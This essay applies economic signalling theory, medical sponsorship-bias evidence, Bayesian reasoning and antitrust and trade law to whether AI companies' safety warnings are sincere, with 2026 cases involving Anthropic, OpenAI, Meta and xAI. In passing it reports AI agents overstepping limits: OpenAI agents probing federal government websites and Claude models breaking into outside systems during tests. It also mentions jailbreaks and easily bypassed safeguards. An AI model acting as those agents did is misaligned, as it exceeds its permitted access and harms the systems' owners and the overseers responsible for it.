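In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that an Anthropic safety policy could plausibly be called anticompetitive. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and by late July he worked for OpenAI. He was probably referring to Anthropic's practice of quietly downgrading some requests because of national security concerns. Users learned of the practice after the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, and it caused an uproar. Two days later, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

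Secrecy makes the charge plausible. Suppose a startup uses Fable 5 to build a tool that checks software for security flaws, and Anthropic sells a similar tool. If Anthropic secretly weakens the model's answers to some of the startup's requests, the startup's tool misses flaws and its customers leave, perhaps for Anthropic's. The startup can't complain or switch to another model, because it doesn't know why its tool is failing. Anthropic could cause this harm unintentionally by setting a filter too broadly.

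Secrecy also has a safety purpose, because an attacker who knows that a filter has caught a request can keep rewording it until a version gets through. But an honest, paying customer may rely on a bad answer, so Anthropic was right to change the policy. The startup can now see the problem and take its business elsewhere. It could still lose to Anthropic's own tool if the filter applied to the startup's requests but not the tool's, and a notice to users would not reveal that difference.

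## How can outsiders tell whether a company believes its own warnings?

Outsiders can't find out whether Anthropic held back Mythos out of fear of the model or for publicity just by asking, because a company would give the same answer whether or not it believed its own warnings. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their results apply fairly well to AI companies.

### What a company can tell us with words alone

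Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check, but it can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. If the two want slightly different things, the receiver can't trust an exact figure, but the sender can credibly say which of several ranges the truth falls in. The further apart their interests are, the fewer ranges the sender can credibly distinguish.

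Suppose the danger of a new model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires. The developer wants them 10 points stricter, because strict rules hurt its rivals. It would exaggerate any exact figure, so the regulator ignores exact figures. But the developer can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The regulator then assumes the danger is in the middle of the stated range and sets the rules at 15 or 65. At exactly 30, the developer would want rules of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it gains nothing by lying. If it wanted rules only 2 points stricter than the regulator did, it could credibly say which of five ranges the danger fell in. If it wanted them 25 points stricter, the regulator could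 learn nothing from what it said.

For a developer that wants rules 10 points looser, the dividing line moves to 70. If it says "above the line", the regulator learns that the danger is between 70 and 100. If the first developer says the same thing, the regulator learns only that the danger is between 30 and 100. So a warning would be more informative from Meta or Nvidia than from Anthropic, and reassurance would be more informative from Anthropic than from Meta.

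*Cheap Talk*, a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who wants the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing if one's gain is always the other's loss. The interests of AI companies and the public partly overlap, and nobody knows exactly how much.

### When an act separates the sincere from the insincere

A company's acts can be better evidence of its beliefs than its words if only a company that believes its own warnings would find those acts worthwhile. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In a version of its model taught in the lecture *Signaling*, an able worker is worth $350,000 to an employer and a less able one $250,000. Both can claim to be able. But if a degree costs the able worker less than $100,000 in money and effort, and the other worker more, only the able worker will get one. The employer can then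 rely on the degree as evidence of ability, even if it taught the worker nothing.

A costly signal from an AI company works in the same way. It separates the two types of company if

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

Suppose a company gains 100 if outsiders believe its warnings, because regulators will be gentler and cautious customers will buy more. A six-month pause in training costs any company 150 in lost sales. A sincere company also thinks the pause makes a disaster less likely, which it values at 70, so it ends up 20 better off if it pauses and is believed. An insincere company puts no value on the safety work, so pausing would leave it 50 worse off even if it were believed. Only the sincere company pauses, so outsiders can infer from a pause that a company believes its warnings.

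Now suppose the company is so far ahead that its customers have no better alternative, and a pause costs only 30 in sales. The sincere company would pause even if nobody was watching, but the insincere one would pause too, because it would lose 30 in sales and gain a reputation worth 100. Outsiders would see the same pause in both cases, so they couldn't use it to tell whether the company was sincere.

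The signal also fails if a reputation for caution becomes more valuable. When legislators are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, that reputation might be worth 200, so a company that believes none of its warnings would still profit from a pause that costs 150. And if a pause would cost 300 in sales, neither company pauses, so continuing to train doesn't show that a company is insincere.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 brief. It distinguished between costs a company pays at once, costs it pays in instalments, and public promises that would be embarrassing to break. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds the question of how easily a company can get credit for an act without performing it. A company could easily get credit for a pause in training without pausing, because training happens inside a data centre and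 the public learns about the pause from the company.

### Acting against one's own interest

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave the company a chance to show what it believed at a financial cost. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Amodei refused to back down, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

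Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking, because the Pentagon had threatened it beforehand. The refusal had some commercial benefits. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the refusal may also help Anthropic recruit researchers who don't want to build weapons. But a company is unlikely to defy the US government to get more downloads.

The courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from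 doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority evidently thought Anthropic might act on its principles, and so implicitly treated them as sincere.

The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic means what it says about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence about the company's other warnings, since a company can sincerely object to autonomous weapons and still exaggerate the chance that AI will escape human control.

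OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is harder to interpret. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down. Experts who spoke to the Russian business station BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI would give its rivals time to catch up, and thought the pause might be partly public relations.

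The pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power because its new Astra model was so popular, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI could presumably use some of the computers meant for training its next model to serve paying customers.

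Other evidence favours OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so the pause began five days before the announcement. A company that only wanted headlines would have had no reason to wait before announcing it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after tightening security and cutting off internet access.

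Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, although smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security brought "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI will have to keep devoting computing power to monitoring long after the news coverage ends, so this is probably a better signal than either pause, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the figure.

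OpenAI's eleven-day pause is decent evidence that it thought its agents were dangerous. A company that cared only about money might also have paused, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, but only if it thought another break-in was fairly likely. We can't tell from the pause whether OpenAI also believes its larger warnings about superintelligence.

This test is only as reliable as our knowledge of a company's interests, since an apparent sacrifice may bring gains we can't see. We also can't use it to confirm that a company is sincere when its beliefs match its interests. Opposing chip controls is good for Nvidia's sales, so we can't tell from its opposition whether Jensen Huang believed his arguments.

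### Telling investors, regulators and the public the same thing

If a company tells senators that its product could cause a catastrophe and tells investors that the risks are small, it is misleading at least one of them. Under American securities law, investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of the documents it files before selling shares, so the company has some reason to describe its risks honestly there.

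Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI greatly speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares went on sale, the company said it had met this threshold. It based this on expected progress rather than on observations of current models. The filing is consistent with what Amodei wrote publicly in September, that AI was accelerating its own development. It is less consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, which understated the acceleration, according to a November review by METR, an independent evaluator.

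Risk statements in a filing are poor evidence of what managers believe. A lawyer risks almost nothing by listing a danger that the managers think is far-fetched, but could get in trouble for omitting one that comes true. Some investors also welcome the acceleration of AI research, and may read a warning that Anthropic's models are improving faster and faster as a reason to buy the shares.

Meta's annual reports have told investors that the company can't control how other people use the AI technology it makes available, and that they may use it to spread harmful content. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg publicly argued that the real threat was the concentration of AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Both statements can be true, but a legislator who heard only Zuckerberg's argument would miss a risk that Meta thought its investors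 should know about.

Consistency across audiences is good evidence that a company believes what it says only when those audiences reward different answers. Nvidia has told Washington, the public and its investors that export controls help its foreign competitors, but it would have said so whether or not it was true, because the message serves the same purpose with all three.

### Holding a position after the market changes

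In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models would be safer than closed ones. Meta was behind OpenAI at the time, and giving its models away weakened companies that sold theirs. A year later, Meta had spent billions of dollars on a new superintelligence laboratory and was beginning to hope for the lead. At about the same time, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns.

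In fairness to Zuckerberg, he had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta might stop releasing its models if their abilities changed fundamentally. The test's weakness is that technology changes along with market positions, and a sincere person should change their mind when the facts change.

Sam Altman asked for licences in 2023 and opposed them in 2025. His reversal is harder to explain by new facts, because the models had become more capable in the meantime. Amodei moved in the opposite direction as Anthropic caught up with its rivals, but the models had also become much more dangerous by then, so either new facts or competitive advantage could explain his change of mind.

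Elon Musk has been more consistent than any of them. He has warned about AI since at least 2014, before he had an AI company to protect, and he still supported SB 1047 after he had one.

### Accepting rules that bind oneself most

Musk does much worse if we ask whom his proposals would have restricted. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023, which asked for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada 13 days earlier, although the public didn't learn this until April. The pause would have stopped OpenAI, which was well ahead, but Musk could have complied fully without losing anything because xAI had no model to pause. Its first model, Grok, was released in November and was weaker than GPT-4.

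Elon Musk's signature on the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development is almost worthless as a signal. It wasn't necessarily dishonest, since he had been saying similar things for nine years. His support for California's SB 1047 is better evidence, because the bill would probably have applied to his own company, xAI.

This test also applies to opponents of regulation. If Meta is confident that open models are safe, it could show this by offering to pay for the damage people do with them. Instead it opposed SB 1047, whose early text might have made the company responsible for some of that damage. This doesn't prove that Meta secretly thinks its models are dangerous, because a company can reasonably refuse to insure the conduct of millions of strangers.

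A company can pass this test with little sacrifice by endorsing a rule that it already follows, as Anthropic mostly did with SB 53, or one that it expects legislators to reject. It can also write the rule itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, says the company will also "continue to use and evolve" its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks. That policy may go further than the law requires, but OpenAI can loosen it without outside approval.

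### Keeping promises when they become expensive

Several developers have made safety promises and then dropped them or failed to keep them:

| Developer | Promise | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind | Adopted a policy in February 2026 with no firm promise to pause alone |
| OpenAI | In 2023, to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligent AI | Disbanded the team responsible in May 2024 |
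| Google | In 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms | Removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| xAI | In February 2025, to publish a revised safety policy within three months | Published it in August |

*Fortune* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's team never received the promised computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. This is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. It received credit for more than two years for a promise that had required little of it, then withdrew the promise as its models approached the abilities that might have made the promise hard to keep.

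Yet Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week. It kept one costly commitment and gave up another, so neither sincerity nor cynicism alone easily explains its behavior.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026. It had promised in its Preparedness Framework that if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. It kept much of its work on Astra paused and let each part resume once that part met stricter security requirements. Five weeks later so many customers were using Astra that OpenAI was short of computing power. OpenAI arguably kept its promise, because it specified safeguards. But it was the only judge of whether they were adequate, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first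 in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

Broken promises are some of the best evidence we have, but they come only once keeping a promise conflicts with the company's interests, and by then the company may have benefited from it for years. The test also disadvantages companies that promise a lot, since a developer that never offered to pause can't break its word. If critics punish only broken promises, companies will have a reason not to make any.

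### Self-serving bias

Even if a company passes all five tests, its managers may believe their warnings partly because the warnings are profitable. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this kind of bias. Participants received the same testimony from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned one person in each pair to act for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. The two tried to agree on a settlement, and if they failed, both paid costs and a judge's decision applied.

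Before bargaining, the participants privately guessed what the judge would award and earned a bonus if they were close, so they had a reason to be honest. But in one experiment, those acting for the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher, on average, than those acting for the driver. Both sides had read the same pages and sincerely come to believe what suited them.

The experimenters then varied when people learned their roles. Among pairs who learned them before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. This suggests that the bias came mostly from how people weighed the evidence as they read it. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe real negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards compared local salaries with those in similar districts. Each side tended to choose districts that supported its own case.

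People who work at AI companies know which conclusions would help their company when they read the evidence. A researcher with shares in a lab may see an ambiguous test result and sincerely conclude that AI is about to become enormously powerful, that the lab's rivals are reckless, and that the lab's own precautions are good. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. Anthropic may well have believed this, but between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, as it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

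The bias affects the other side just as much. Huang had good commercial reasons to find Huawei's progress impressive, and David Sacks's AI investments gave him reasons to find worries about AI overblown. Campaign groups that raise money by warning about AI can be biased too.

One way to check for financial bias is to see whether the belief or the money came first. Amodei and Jack Clark were worried about AI safety before they founded Anthropic, so Anthropic's profits can't have created the worry, although they may have shaped it since. But employees also choose where to work. If people who fear AI choose Anthropic and people who don't fear it choose Meta, then the opinions within each company aren't independent, and a thousand worried employees at Anthropic are little more evidence of danger than a dozen would be.

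Warning people about the bias did little to reduce it in the experiments. Asking participants to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, cutting the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Before publishing a warning, an AI company could similarly ask its staff to write the best case that the danger is exaggerated or that the proposed rule would mainly help the company.

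### Different people in the same company

A company doesn't have beliefs the way a person does. It employs researchers who may be frightened by a model, salespeople who need to sell it, and lobbyists who want a bill that can pass. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI, but fewer than one in ten of their employees signed it. Some of the others may have disagreed with it, and some may not have bothered to sign.

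Disagreements inside a company sometimes become public. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's 2023 brief on costly signals, was also on OpenAI's board. The brief praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude and suggested that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had encouraged other companies to cut corners. Sam Altman, who like Toner had publicly warned about the dangers of AI, complained to her that the criticism could damage OpenAI. That November the board dismissed him, for reasons that went well beyond the brief. Within five days he was back and Toner was leaving the board.

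The mix of people at a company also changes over time. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team that was supposed to get 20% of the computing power, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". More employees had resigned by September 2026, according to Siddiqui. When the most worried people leave, those who remain are less worried on average, and a warning that leaders believed when they wrote it may no longer describe what the company believes.

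## How can a warning be judged when its source stands to gain?

Legislators have to decide whether a danger is real and whether a rule would help, often when most of what they know about the danger comes from companies with money at stake. Even if they could read Dario Amodei's mind, they would learn only what he believes about AI, and he could be wrong.

### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

A locksmith who tells you that your back door is open may want to sell you a lock, but you can check the door yourself. The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of what supports it. C. S. Lewis mockingly named a common version "Bulverism", in which a critic assumes that a speaker is wrong and then explains why they said it. David Sacks did this in his post about "fear-mongering", and so do people who dismiss Sacks because he invests in AI.

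A source's motive matters when readers can't check its claims themselves. Suppose an AI company tests a competitor's model on 20 kinds of dangerous request. The competitor's model does worse than the company's own on three and better on 17, and the company publishes only those three results. The published numbers are correct, but they mislead readers about how the models compare. If the company had published all 20 results, along with the tests, its motive would hardly matter. A company's motive is therefore a reason to ask what it left out, but its published results still count as evidence.

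### Sponsorship bias in drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence on how much a source with a stake in the results can distort research, because drug companies pay for many clinical trials and others pay for the rest. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared the two groups of trials. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

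| What Cochrane compared | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
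| Blinding was satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful.

Some of this may be innocent, since companies may pay mostly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry studies matched their own results less often.

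The usual checks for bad research also failed to detect the problem. Industry studies randomly assigned patients and kept track of them about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the drug. Cochrane concluded that industry studies have a bias that these checks can't explain. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the choice of question, the design and the "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company can get the result it wants from a perfectly run trial by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's.

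The pattern seems to have continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost with other funders. Successful trials probably get cited more, so the share among all trials may be lower.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, reported larger benefits when they had no industry money. But 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. One possible reason is that a company wants accurate animal tests before it pays for a much more expensive human trial, but still wants the published paper to sound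 good.

An AI company similarly has good reason to test its models honestly, because it needs to know what they can do, but it also chooses which tests to publish and how to describe them. A developer's claim that its own model is safe and works well is the closest match to a drug company's claim. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was both a warning and a claim that the product worked. We should read a company's test results before its conclusions, and ask who chose the tests.

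### How much should an interested warning count?

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that some AI risk is serious. A company that would profit from a rule then warns about it. The company would give this warning 90% of the time if the risk were serious, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(serious | warning) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

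Of 1,000 such risks, for example, 300 would be serious. The company would warn about 270 of those and 420 of the other 700, so 270 of its 690 warnings, or 39%, would be right.

Now suppose the warning comes from a company that would lose money from the rule. The company would rather keep quiet, so it warns about only 60% of serious risks and 10% of the others. Of its 250 warnings, 180 are right, so the legislator's estimate should rise to 72%.

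| Source | Estimate before | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 30% | 39% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 72% | 16% |

So a warning from a company that stands to gain is weak evidence for the risk, but it isn't evidence against the risk. If the company would give the warning no matter what, the estimate stays at 30%. It would fall only if the company were more likely to warn when the risk was not serious, for instance to distract people from a different danger. Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of this, but they would need to show it.

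When a company would profit from giving a warning but doesn't, that is fairly good evidence that there is nothing to warn about (last column of the table).

If three companies that each stood to gain gave the same warning independently, the estimate would rise to 59%. But AI companies hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and often want the same rules, so three warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

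Evidence that other people can check is worth much more. Suppose outsiders run a test that comes out positive for 90% of serious risks and 10% of the others. A positive result would raise the legislator's estimate from 30% to 79% without a warning from the company and to 85% with one, so it hardly matters who gave the warning once there is a good test.

The numbers are invented, and real sources are hard to sort into the two groups. Amazon's report about the Mythos 5 jailbreak, for example, seemed to go against its interests as an investor in Anthropic, but Amazon also develops competing models.

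### Four questions for a policymaker

A policymaker who has to decide on a proposed safety rule could ask four questions, in this order:

1. Is the danger shown by evidence that others can check?
2. How much does the technology add to the danger that already exists?
3. Would the proposed measure reduce the danger?
4. Would a measure that does less harm to competition work as well?

None of these questions is about who proposed the rule. Motives matter when the answer to the first question is no, because the policymaker then has only someone's word to go on. Acting may still be right if the possible harm is very large, but a sensible first step would be to make the company hand over its evidence.

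The second question is about marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess it for open-weight models. An analyst using their method specifies who might do what with the model, how large that risk already is, and how people defend against it now. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could cope, and states every assumption.

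Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. The six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, though their conclusions could still be right. The added risk also depended on the type of misuse. It was already considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a laptop. The researchers thought it was low for finding software flaws automatically.

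That second finding is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models like Mythos have since become much better at finding flaws. But because they stated their assumption, a reader in 2026 can see which part of the argument to redo.

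Several of the authors worked for organisations with an interest in open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. That is a reason to check their work, as it is with Anthropic's warnings, and they made their work easy to check.

### A limit on open-weight models

Suppose Congress considers a ban on publishing the weights of any model that can carry out a long attack on a company network, like the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos completed in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would gain because they could still sell access to such models. Meta, Nvidia and the startups that build on open models would lose.

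**Can others check the evidence?** Anyone can download an open model and test it, so claims about open models are easier to check than claims about closed ones. The US government's testing centre tested DeepSeek's models and found their safeguards easy to get round. Those models were well behind American ones at hacking, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has since nearly matched the best American models overall. If closed models can carry out the simulated attack, open ones probably can too, or will be able to within months.

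There is also evidence of real misuse. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illicit resellers. The centre doesn't sell models, so its warning deserves more weight than a developer's. It also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

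How much harm open models add depends on what we compare them with. Suppose a gang would break into 10 companies a month with ordinary tools, 14 with a stolen account for a closed model, and 15 with an open model. The open model adds five break-ins compared with ordinary tools, but only one compared with the closed model. Lobbyists will quote the figure that suits their client, which is five for a closed developer and one for Meta. The law would leave closed models on sale, so the comparison with closed models is the right one for judging it.

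Criminals and spies do misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic could ban the accounts once it noticed, whereas the gang in my example keeps its open model for good. The real difference between open and closed models is therefore probably larger than the single month in that example.

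OpenAI tried to measure this kind of added risk in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it reported that the copy was less capable than its closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do, though it may have been slightly more capable than them in biology. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was right to ask how much risk the release would add. The answer would be different for a model as capable as Mythos.

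**Would the law reduce the danger?** The proposal is weakest on this question. An American law can't stop Moonshot AI from publishing a model in China, and criminals would download it even if that were illegal. If a foreign open model is already as good as the one Meta wants to publish, blocking Meta's does almost nothing. The law would work better if other countries, above all China, adopted it too, or if the American model were well ahead of every other open one. In that case, a delay of even a few months would give defenders time to fix flaws, as Mozilla did with its early access to Mythos.

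**Would something less harmful work as well?** For hacking, I think a temporary delay would provide most of the benefit. A developer could test its model after trying to strip out the safeguards, as OpenAI did. If the model were much more dangerous than what was already available, the developer would give it to companies that maintain important software and wait, say, 90 days before publishing it. Meta could still release open models, and startups could build on them. Sexual images call for a different remedy. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the general models from spreading, but that authorities could go after versions adapted for making these images, and the sites that share them.

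On the evidence available in December 2026, a permanent ban on publishing models above a certain level of hacking ability therefore fails the last two questions, while a delay with a test passes, at least for models ahead of other open ones. Biology could be an exception. If an open model could help somebody start a pandemic, 90 days might not be enough to prepare, and a ban could be justified even if it reduced the chance only a little. We can't tell from the evidence about hacking whether any open model is close to having that ability.

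Even with answers to these questions, a legislator has to decide how much risk is worth taking. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't weigh the added risk of open models against their benefits, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### How American law treats lobbying with mixed motives

Courts have long dealt with self-interested safety warnings. In the early 1950s, railroads in the eastern United States were losing freight to trucks and hired a public relations firm to tell people that heavy trucks ruined the roads, broke the law and endangered other drivers. The firm often made its material look as if it came from independent citizens' groups. The governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and the truckers sued the railroads under antitrust law.

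The trial judge ruled against the railroads because he found that their only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. He found that the railroads had distorted "a dramatic fragment of truth" by emphasis and repetition, though he didn't find that any particular statement was false. This is another example of the selection problem.

The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961) that people may ask the government for laws even if they only want to hurt a competitor. Its reasons were partly constitutional, but it also noted that governments get much of their information from "people with just such a hope of personal advantage", so legislators would know less if the law silenced everyone with a financial interest. The Court called the railroads' deception reprehensible but said that antitrust law did not apply to it.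 The truckers had used similar tricks, and they later won a law allowing heavier trucks.

The Court left an exception for a "sham", in which somebody pretends to seek government action but really wants to interfere directly with a competitor. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), it explained how to recognise a sham lawsuit. Eight film studios had sued a Palm Springs hotel for copyright infringement because it rented videodiscs to its guests. The studios lost, and the hotel argued that they had never believed in their own case.

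The Court said that a judge must first ask whether the lawsuit was "objectively baseless", meaning that no reasonable person could have expected to win. The judge may look at the motive only if the lawsuit was baseless. The studios had a reasonable case, so it didn't matter what they believed.

I think AI warnings should also be judged in this order, with merits before motive. But the test is too easy to pass to be much use to a legislator. Almost no AI warnings, and few arguments against regulation, are so baseless that no reasonable person could believe them. The law protects Anthropic's right to ask for rules and Meta's right to oppose them, but it gives Congress no way to choose between them. The protection also has limits. It didn't cover the steel-conduit maker Allied Tube when it packed a private standards vote.

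### Disguised restrictions on trade

Trade law is more demanding. Governments often say they are restricting imports to protect health or the environment, but sometimes they are really protecting their own companies. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a government break the usual trade rules for certain good reasons, as long as the measure is not "a disguised restriction on international trade" (WTO, *Analytical Index of the GATT*).

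METI's *Justifiable Reasons*, a guide by Japan's trade ministry, explains how judges at the World Trade Organization apply this to health measures. They first check that the aim is on the list. Then they decide whether the measure is necessary by weighing how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade. The complaining country can then propose an alternative that restricts trade less. If the alternative is affordable and would work as well, the original measure fails. Finally, they look at how the government applies the measure in practice.

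The details of a measure often reveal the motive behind it. China, for example, restricted exports of certain raw materials and said it was conserving them. A country trying to conserve its minerals would have mined less, but China hadn't limited mining, and its companies were digging up more than before.

A rule with a good aim can still lose a legal challenge if the government makes exceptions that undermine that aim. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because old tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed. The judges accepted that the ban was necessary for health, but ruled against it because Brazil still allowed imports from its partners in a South American trade bloc, whose tyres posed the same health risk.

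We can ask the same thing about AI rules. If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models for being easy to jailbreak but allowed American ones that were just as easy, the ban would look a lot like Brazil's. The chip controls are harder to judge this way because governments usually defend such controls under a separate national security exception.

This test may be too strict. Public Citizen, which campaigns against many trade agreements, counted 48 attempts to use these exceptions up to February 2022, only two of them successful. It seems likely that the test struck down some honest measures, even if most of the other 46 were protectionist. A legislator who held every AI rule to the same standard would end up with very few rules.

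### Apple's privacy pop-up

In April 2021 Apple began requiring other companies' iPhone apps to ask permission, through a pop-up Apple had designed, before tracking people for advertising. Apple said the policy, called App Tracking Transparency, protected privacy. It also made business harder for companies that depend on advertising, while Apple sells advertising of its own. Associations of advertisers and publishers complained to France's competition authority, and they had an interest too, because their members made money from tracking.

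France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the pop-up that asks users whether an app may track them. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority said that it had no objection to the pop-up's aim and that Apple was free to protect its users more than the law required, but it objected to how Apple had done so. The pop-up didn't meet the requirements of French privacy law, so apps had to show a second one of their own. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice but could refuse it once. Apple at first didn't ask users of its own apps at all, and later asked them only once. Small publishers suffered most because they had little data of their own.

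The authority asked France's privacy regulator whether a fairer pop-up would protect people as well, which is the fourth of the policymaker's questions. The regulator said that small changes would be enough. That answer was decisive, so the authority didn't have to decide whether Apple really cared about privacy.

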